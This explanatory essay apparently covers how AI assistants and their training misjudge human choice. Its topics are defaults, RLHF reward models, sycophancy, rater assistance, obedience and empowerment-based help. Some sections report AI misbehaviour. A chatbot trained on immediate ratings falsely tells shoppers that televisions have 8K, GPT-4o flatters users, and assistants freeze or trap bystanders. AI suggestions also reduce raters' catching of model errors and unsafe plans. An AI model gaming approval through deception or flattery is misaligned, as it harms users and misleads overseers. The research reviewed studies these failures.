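A designer who is unsure of people's preferences could set no default and make them choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American company that did this by accident. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees joined only if they called. Three months after starting work, 69% of those who had to return the form had joined, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The second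 group took 30 months to reach 69%.

Making people choose also has drawbacks, since it takes time and the deadline may come at a bad moment. Carroll and colleagues built a model to compare these drawbacks with those of a default. In their model, the loss from a default grows with the square of its distance from what suits the person, so halving that distance cuts the loss to a quarter. Tailoring defaults helps because people who receive the same default then differ less in what suits them.

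A simplified example shows how the best policy depends on why people are passive. Suppose choosing a plan takes $50 worth of effort. An assistant picks a default that is right for 80% of people and costs the other 20% $30 a month. We can compare this default with forcing people to choose, and with a deliberately bad default that costs everyone $80 a month to push them to choose.

People who weigh the costs sensibly leave either bad default at once. Procrastinators intend to leave but count anything after today at half its value. With the $30 loss, they compare $50 of effort now with half the total of a $30 loss and $50 of effort later, which is $40, so they put it off. Next month they make the same comparison and put it off again. With the $80 loss, half the total is $65, which is more than $50, so they act now. People who aren't paying attention never act. The table gives the average loss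 per person over a year, including the effort of choosing.

| Policy | Weigh the costs | Procrastinate | Don't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored default, right for 80% | $10 | $72 | $72 |
| Forced choice | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Deliberately poor default | $50 | $50 | $960 |

The tailored default is best for people who weigh the costs. It could never do worse for them than a forced choice, because anyone it doesn't suit can pay the $50 and leave. For people who don't notice, it is better than a forced choice only if it is wrong for fewer than 50/360, or about 14%, of them. If the assistant were right for 90% of people, the average loss among those who don't notice would fall to $36, and the tailored default would be the best policy in every column.

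Economists have seriously considered setting deliberately poor defaults for procrastinators, because a mildly bad default can harm them more than a terrible one. But a poor default is disastrous for people who don't notice it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues therefore conclude that when people are passive because they aren't paying attention, the default should be as good for them as possible.

(Carroll and colleagues' own model is richer. The effort of choosing varies over time, so a default has the advantage of letting people wait for a convenient moment. It also assumes that people foresee their own delays.)

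#### Which kind of passivity is it?

The retirement evidence fits procrastination better than the Medicare evidence does. Among employees who had to call to join, those who eventually chose higher savings rates, and so had more to lose by waiting, tended to join sooner. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to employees who hadn't joined the plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of the 123 who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of the 1,380 who didn't answer. If forgetting had been the main obstacle, the survey should have reminded more of those who answered to join. But this is weak evidence, because only four of them joined.

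The forced-choice row in the table also holds only if people do choose, and choose well. An assistant doesn't force a choice by sending a notification that nobody reads. At the first company, about 95% returned the form, probably because it came with legally required paperwork and the human resources department chased people who forgot. Medicare members also received letters about their new plans, but most did nothing.

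People may also know less than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think employees are fairly good judges of how much to save but poor judges of how to invest it, and suggest making employees choose a savings rate while keeping a default for the investments.

### Agents that act on remembered preferences

An AI agent that buys, books or configures things from remembered preferences is also setting defaults. Suppose a user asks an agent to add oat milk to the weekly shop because a friend is staying. If the agent remembers the oat milk but not the friend, it will make the Nest's mistake and keep ordering it, even though, unlike the Nest, it was told the reason. If it then counts every order the user doesn't cancel as approval, it will treat ten unwanted cartons as ten approved purchases. A user who never checks the order would produce the same record whatever the agent bought.

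The Nest interviews took place in 2012 and the Medicare records end in 2015, so they can't show how often current agents make these mistakes. A language-model agent may do better than a thermostat, because people can tell it that a change is just for this week. It may also do more damage, because it can act in many more areas of a person's life and some of its actions are hard to undo, such as buying a flight that may not be refundable.

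The comparison between a tailored default and a forced choice applies here too, with a quick question in place of a form. Suppose the owner would pay $1 to avoid answering the question and won't notice a mistake in time to reverse it. If a wrong carton of milk wastes $5, the agent should buy without asking when it is more than 80% sure. If a wrong flight wastes $200, it should be more than 99.5% sure. An agent that overestimates how often its owner checks its purchases will set both thresholds too low. An agent that takes silence as approval will also overestimate how likely it is to be right, and so how close it is to those thresholds.

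## Do language-model assistants misjudge how people choose?

An agent that counts uncancelled orders as approval misreads its owner once it is in use. A language model can develop a similar fault earlier, during training. Developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, and they need a model of how people rate to turn those ratings into a measure of quality.

### The choice model inside the ratings

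The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

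Here r(A) is the worth of answer A. This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so the estimated difference in worth is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A.

The formula copes fairly well with raters who are merely careless. Suppose alert raters would choose A 90% of the time, but they get tired and answer half of the comparisons at random. They then choose A 70% of the time, and the estimated difference shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. A still comes out ahead. (Tired raters do more damage if they fall back on a rule, such as choosing the longer answer.)

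Raters' taste for agreement can lead the reward model to score the worse answer higher. Suppose an honest answer is worth 1 more to the user than a flattering one, but flattery adds 2 to how good an answer seems when it is rated. Raters will choose the flattering answer 73% of the time, and the reward model will score it 1 higher. As in the canteen example, more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

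Raters also judge advice before they know how it will turn out. Their ratings depend on the outcome they predict, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about bad advice.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters judge shopping advice too early. Their simulated shop sells three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot can see which products have which features, but the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one product or none.

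True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable television costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.67.

The researchers trained small open models, including Llama-2-7B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, replaced the human raters. It rated the chatbot either straight after the conversation or with a simulated outcome added, such as whether the product met the requirement. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B under two training methods. In online training, a reward model scores new answers as the chatbot produces them. In offline training, the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

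| Training | When the rater judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. True utility averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. They would have been better off leaving the shop, so compared with leaving, the chatbot caused net harm. In one conversation, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on later ratings said that none of the three had it.

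Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the chatbot out of five after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
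| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Both versions had the same goal. The only change was when the rater judged, and it turned a net harm into a benefit, so by the substitution test the first chatbot had a choice-model error.

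The experiment shows how this error can arise, but the error may be larger or smaller in practice. A language model produced the training ratings, and the researchers assigned the human participants their requirements. A product either met the requirement or didn't, whereas the results of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear and still be hard to judge.

Simulated outcomes are only as good as the simulator, but the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, online training still produced a positive true utility of 0.12. The simulator can also work without seeing the conversation, so that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

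Liang and colleagues also prove that raters who see enough of the consequences choose almost as they would if they saw them all. If raters see N steps ahead, what they miss changes the difference in worth between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The proof assumes that raters are noisily rational about whatever they see. It therefore shows that hindsight can make up for poor foresight, but not that it would correct a preference for flattery.

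### Approval as a measure of benefit

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

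One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

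On this account, OpenAI made a choice-model error by relying too much on short-term approval as a sign that the assistant was helping people. But flattered users may also come back more often, and if OpenAI wanted that for the revenue, it made a goal error. The reversal doesn't show which error it made, because bad publicity could have prompted it in either case.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,604 participants considered personal conflicts with help from an AI model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

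The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. Some participants may have been right to stand their ground. But if the agreeable answers did harm them, judging the assistant by their ratings or by how many of them came back would have rewarded that harm.

### Predicting people as if they were rational

Language models also learn about people from text, much of which has been edited to remove mistakes. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that this may lead models to overestimate how logically people behave.

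They tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had already answered each question. The researchers asked five models to predict what a person would choose. They then compared the predictions with people's choices and with a rational rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The table gives the correlations when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

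| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o followed expected value much more closely than Llama-3-70B did, but was no better at predicting people's choices. Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 arises because the models gave one answer per question, while the human figures are proportions, which can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But Liu and colleagues found a similar, slightly weaker pattern when they asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble.

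When the models didn't write out their reasoning, their predictions were less rational but no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices, and it seems to have ignored the probabilities in some questions. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

Choosing the option with the lower expected value isn't always a mistake. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may value certainty. An assistant that predicted they would gamble would still misjudge them, and might book them a non-refundable fare because it is cheaper on average.

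Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. They used 47 decisions from an earlier psychology experiment, each showing which of several sets of objects somebody had picked. The models ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular object. For example, someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others probably likes that sweet a lot. When the objects were sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and 0.97 with human observers' ranking.

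People tend to overestimate each other's rationality in the same way that language models do. This makes the models' error hard to notice, because their explanations of someone's behaviour will seem sensible to most observers. A developer who checked these explanations against human opinion would find close agreement, even when the person had chosen by mistake.

#### Do newer models still do this?

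Liu and colleagues' models date from 2024. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including the later Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (listed in The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). The models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and success depends on anticipating the others' picks. They overestimated how strategically people would think, and often lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*.

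*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Given all of a person's other answers to a personality questionnaire, the best model predicted the missing answer 49% of the time. In economic games scored from 0 to 100, the lowest average error in predicting a player's next move was 17.7 points. These models are still poor at predicting individuals, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they tend to predict more rational choices than people make, so it can't show whether that bias has gone.

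Huang and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ. The models' predictions had only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's actual behaviour. Some narrowing is reasonable, because the best guess about someone you know little about is close to the average. It becomes an error when developers use the predictions to represent a whole population, as they may when they test assistants on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users are also too polite and cooperative.

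#### Models that are swayed themselves

A model can expect people to be rational and still make irrational choices itself. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They varied the context with cues that lead people to focus on quality or on price. All 12 models chose the expensive product more often with the quality cues than with the price cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often.

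People's choices shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. In the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue produced both changes. A model can therefore match people's choices without weighing price and quality as they do, and its predictions may fail when price or quality changes.

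These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that models also choose rationally when asked to play a person choosing between gambles. But a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble, while no such calculation determines how much a jam's quality is worth. Sun and colleagues found that neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect of context.

Some of this sensitivity may be useful in a shopping agent. If someone says a purchase is a treat, they may well want the better jam. A gift card is a weaker reason to spend more, especially since the models were told the buyer would keep any unspent balance. Paying with one still raised the share of expensive choices by 36% compared with paying from a bank account.

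### What shoppers see first

An assistant that only summarises information can also change what people choose. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon places with its customer reviews. In a preregistered experiment, 278 Americans considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They read each product's description, then either an AI summary or some reviews, then the other. At each stage they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

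Whichever source people saw first anchored their judgement. Reviews could still change their minds after a summary, but a summary had less influence after the reviews. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more, so asking shoppers what influenced them may not reveal the summary's effect.

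As with position bias, a shop makes a choice-model error if it learns from purchases without allowing for what people read first. It could correct this error by varying the order. A shop that puts favourable summaries first to sell more has a goal error. Wang and colleagues chose the order themselves and asked about hypothetical purchases, so their experiment can't show which error a real shop is making.

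### When AI helps people judge AI

As language models produce longer and more complex answers, raters find it harder to spot mistakes, and developers have started giving raters AI help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three raters judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the final one.

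Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of questions. Their accuracy was 61.7% when they saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason, and 64.5% when Gemini broke the question into smaller parts and suggested answers to some of them.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. But the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions and by 6.2 points on Liar's Bench, a dataset about deception.

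The help also changed which mistakes people made. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the candidate answers. These were 34.7% of all questions, so the drop lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. On the questions Sonnet got right, raters improved by 7.3 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 4.8. Average accuracy therefore changed little, but raters made substantially fewer of the corrections that make them useful.

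When the model's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, a dataset about values. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters saw the candidates in random order, without their ranks or the model's confidence, so they weren't simply following the model's ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason, or people may favor the same wrong answers that the model ranks highly.

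Breaking questions into parts was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on questions about different cultures, the AI answered 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly checking its work. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans with either kind of help. They recognised 89.7% on their own, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and 84.9% when they worked through the parts.

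Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and don't identify the causal effect of the help. The two kinds of help also used different models, so any difference between their results could come from the method or the model. Neither assistant could search the web, which may partly explain the poor result on factual questions.

If the pattern is causal, it is a problem for training. The Bradley–Terry formula treats a rating as evidence of how much the rater values an answer, and it has no term for what an AI has just suggested. A developer who trains on assisted ratings as if they were independent would repeat the radiologists' mistake of counting shared evidence twice. Training would then reinforce errors that raters had picked up from the model, even if everyone involved wanted accurate answers.

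## Which designs limit the damage when the choice model is wrong?

No choice model is exactly right, so designers need assistants that do little harm when the model is wrong. Copying the person's suggestions, making people choose for themselves and collecting ratings after the outcome all reduce the harm in some settings. An assistant can also give advice instead of acting, follow orders when in doubt, learn how the person chooses, or help without inferring what the person wants. Each of these designs still assumes something about the person.

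### Advising instead of acting

People can ignore an assistant that only gives advice. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, studied how much this helps when the assistant starts out knowing neither the person's preferences nor their biases. In their model, the person first picks an action using the noisily rational formula. They then compare it with the assistant's suggestion and switch with probability

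P(switch) = exp(β₂ × gain) / (1 + exp(β₂ × gain))

The gain is how much better the suggestion seems to the person than their own choice. β₂ sets how reliably they compare the two, and comparing them is easier than finding a good option.

Pre-ordering a burger every day reduced the person's average utility from 0.33 to 0. Suppose the canteen app wrongly suggests a burger every day instead. On 70% of days the person was going to order one anyway. On the other days, switching from salad would lower their utility by 1.10. If β₂ = 1, they switch on a quarter of those days, and their average utility falls to 0.25. If β₂ = 10, they almost never switch, so the bad advice does almost no harm.

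De Peuter and Kaski tested their assistant on two simulated problems. In one, a person managed the stock of three products over 50 periods and was too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand.

| Assistant | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches the person for ten periods, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Acts, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Only advises | 185.5 |
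| Advises or acts | 175.0 |
| Acts, and knows the person's true preferences | 187.6 |

The adviser did almost as well as an assistant that knew the person's preferences from the start. But advice takes the person's time at every step. In the other problem, planning a day trip, the adviser needed 18 interactions to outperform the assistants that took over.

De Peuter and Kaski think advice did better largely because people could ignore bad suggestions. All the assistants were somewhat wrong about people's preferences, and the differences in accuracy between them were too small to explain the results. But the simulated people responded to advice exactly as the assistant's choice model predicted, so the experiments didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. Real people, like the raters who had help from Sonnet, don't always reject bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant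 with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases.

#### A thermostat that makes suggestions

Advice has also been useful in real homes. For *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (2016), Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues interviewed 36 households from a 12-week trial of ThermoCoach, which used sensors to learn when a home was usually empty. It then emailed the household three thermostat schedules that would save energy at those times, with predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a note on how each would affect comfort. People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it or keep their own.

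Households that received these emails saved 4.7% more energy than those that programmed their Nest thermostats by hand, and 12.4% more than those that let the Nest set the schedule. Eight of the 13 households that received suggestions adopted one, and six of those eight had no energy-saving periods in their schedules before. People could also correct for things ThermoCoach had no information about, such as pets, which 25 of the 36 households had.

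The trial doesn't isolate the effect of giving advice. ThermoCoach based its schedules on when people were out, while the Nest based its schedules on their temperature changes, so the two systems differed in more than who made the final decision. The groups were small, and the savings don't measure how comfortable people were. Suggestions also help only people who respond to them, and the Medicare members who ignored letters about their drug plans might have ignored emails like these too.

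### When to follow orders

An assistant that acts on a person's orders has to decide whether to obey when it expects something else to suit them better. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a robot that receives one order per round, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and acts on that estimate. They proved that, if its model is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person never makes mistakes. All of the gain comes from disobeying, because a robot that obeys can't do better than its orders. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

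If the robot's model is wrong, the effect depends on which part is wrong. A robot that assumes the wrong β will still act correctly if it picks the preferences under which the orders are most likely, because the error only rescales its estimates. A robot that also starts with a prior belief about preferences does best when the model is right, but the wrong β can lead it to act incorrectly, because β determines how much weight the orders get against the prior.

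Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features of each option disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

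A robot can also check whether its model is missing features. Suppose a coffee robot's model includes only size and sugar, and the menu offers a small coffee with one sugar, a medium with two and a large with three. If a coffee's value is a weighted sum of size and sugar, the medium can never be the single best choice. If someone orders it because it fits their cup holder, the model can't explain the order, so the robot would choose to disobey. With the right features, such orders should be rare. The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one if that were the only order it had seen. If it would have disobeyed more than occasionally, it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

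The check wouldn't have caught the canteen app's mistake. Early disobedience is a sign of orders that no preference in the model can explain, but a consistent bias often produces orders that the wrong preference explains well. Ordering a burger makes sense for someone who likes burgers, even if this person chose it because they overlooked the salad. A missing feature, by contrast, is a goal error by the substitution test, since a better model of how people choose wouldn't make the robot account for cup holders.

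### Is the person teaching or just acting?

People who know that an assistant is learning from them may act differently to teach it, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume that people do this. In their example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching someone walk to a destination. If it is allowed, someone who just wants to get there is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but someone who is teaching will walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore be too confident that the grass is forbidden when it sees an ordinary walker on the pavement.

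If the robot expects ordinary behaviour and the person is actually teaching, it makes the opposite mistake and learns too little. Milli and Dragan proved that this is never the worse of the two mistakes, in any task where both share the same payoff. Their ranking runs from best to worst:

1. The robot expects teaching, and the person teaches.
2. The robot expects ordinary behaviour, and the person teaches.
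3. The robot expects ordinary behaviour, and the person behaves ordinarily.
4. The robot expects teaching, and the person behaves ordinarily.

The proof compares each outcome with the next. The first is at least as good as the second because in the first the robot gives the best response to a person who teaches. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching is meant to help a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. The third is at least as good as the fourth because in the third the robot gives the best response to ordinary behaviour.

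They then used demonstrations from 60 people who had moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As the proof predicts, expecting teaching from people who weren't teaching was a worse mistake than not expecting it from people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was slightly less accurate at inferring which tiles were penalised than the robot that didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

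One reason is that people varied. The teaching model better described only 70% of those who were trying to teach, whereas the ordinary model better described about 90% of the rest. This variation explains only part of the result, because expecting teaching still worked better in simulations with the same mix of people. Milli and Dragan conclude that real people also depart from the teaching model in unknown ways, and that the simpler assumption works better when they do.

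#### Better predictions, worse inferences

The teaching model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the ordinary model, but it didn't improve inferences about the tiles. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example. In a version with nine diners, three like spicy food and six like mild food.

| Diners | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like spicy food (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
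| Like mild food (6) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One choice model matches these proportions exactly. Another predicts orders less well because it wrongly assumes that people who like mild food order pasta two-thirds of the time. Suppose the assistant initially considers a diner equally likely to be of either kind. When someone orders pasta, the accurate model gives a 50% chance that they like mild food, while the wrong model gives 67%. Two of the three people who ordered pasta do like mild food, so the wrong model is better at inferring tastes.

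The less accurate model does better only because its error offsets the assistant's mistaken assumption that the two kinds of diner are equally common. With the right starting odds of two to one, the accurate model would also give 67%. Improving one part of an assistant can therefore make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

### Learning how the person chooses

An assistant could learn a choice model instead of assuming one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to plan as a person does, biases included. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate biases from preferences, so the method needed extra assumptions. It assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also trained on 7,000 tasks for which the person's preferences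 were given, then inferred their preferences in 1,000 others. Another version was given no preferences but assumed that people plan nearly perfectly. It started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adjusted to fit the data.

The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated people moving around a grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, were drawn to nearby rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also chose at random some of the time. The table averages the paper's results to show how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred preferences.

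| Method | People without random mistakes | People with random mistakes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, people assumed nearly perfect | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning a person's biases was 7 to 10 percentage points better than assuming noisy rationality. But the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced its performance by about as much as learning improved it. For people who made no random mistakes, an exact planner did 9 points better, even though it was wrong about most of their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning. That is true for this group, but the exact planner did far worse with people who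 also made random mistakes, as real people do.

The starting assumptions mattered most. When the version without known goals didn't begin as a near-perfect planner, it earned only 3% of the available reward. The version with known goals needs thousands of examples in which the person's goals are already known, and these would be hard to collect for most real users. Better networks should reduce the planning errors, but they won't remove the need for these assumptions.

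An assistant can also start with a list of possible biases and infer which ones a person has. De Peuter and Kaski tested this in the day-trip problem, where about half of the simulated travellers refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. This is a form of anchoring, a reluctance to move far from a starting point. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether a traveller was anchored did better than both the one that assumed nobody was and the one that assumed everybody was. Before that it had no advantage, because the best additions were usually nearby. This approach needs much less data than learning a whole planner, but it can't find a bias that isn't on the list.

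### Helping without inferring preferences

An assistant could also try to widen the person's options instead of inferring their preferences. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does this using empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. In simple cases, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about, so two possible outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

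Suppose a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may guess B and open the wrong door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where four heavy blocks, which only the robot could move, trapped a person in the middle of a grid.

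| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, and neither could make progress. Maximising empowerment avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Goal inference works better when the robot has a short, correct list of goals.

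Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with two automatic copilots. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site, though neither was given its location. One also received a bonus for keeping a wide range of positions within reach. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other. This comparison doesn't include people playing alone, but the tests with simulated pilots include solo games. One simulated pilot, which made the wrong move 30% of the time, landed successfully in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the copilot that had no bonus and 30.7% with the one that did. The bonus had to be small, because when it was too large the copilot kept hovering and prevented the player from landing.

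#### The choice model comes back

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to more complicated tasks. They measure effective empowerment, which is how much the choices a person actually makes, rather than all the choices they could make, help predict what happens later. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that inferred rewards. They haven't tested the method with real people.

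They also prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. Although the method runs without a choice model, the proof of this guarantee relies on one, because it assumes that the person is noisily rational. It also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

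The canteen example shows what can go wrong when the assistant ignores how people choose. Someone who orders salad on 30% of days and burgers on 70% has an effective empowerment of 0.88 bits, because their order determines their lunch. If the app pointed out the salad every day, they would order it 75% of the time. Their average utility would rise from 0.33 to 0.82, but their effective empowerment would fall to 0.81 bits, because their choices would be less evenly split. An app that maximised effective empowerment would therefore not mention the salad.

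If the app could tell when the person had overlooked the salad, it would count those days as offering no choice. Effective empowerment would then start at 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits, and pointing out the salad would raise it. So the app also needs evidence about which options the person has noticed.

People also have goals that narrow their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then can go to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that always tried to keep options open would work against such goals.

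#### Options for one person, obstacles for another

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant helping one person on a small grid shared with a bystander. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less influence over what happened next than they would with an assistant that acted at random.

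Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what actions they could take. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, possibly because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. Some assistants did harm by doing nothing, for example by leaving a bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit.

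Maximising both people's empowerment together reduced the problem but made the user less successful. The problem is a conflict over whose interests count, so a better model of how the user chooses wouldn't resolve it. A person can also gain influence without being better off. An assistant that acts at random is an odd baseline because it may itself help or hinder the bystander.

### What the newest guarantees promise

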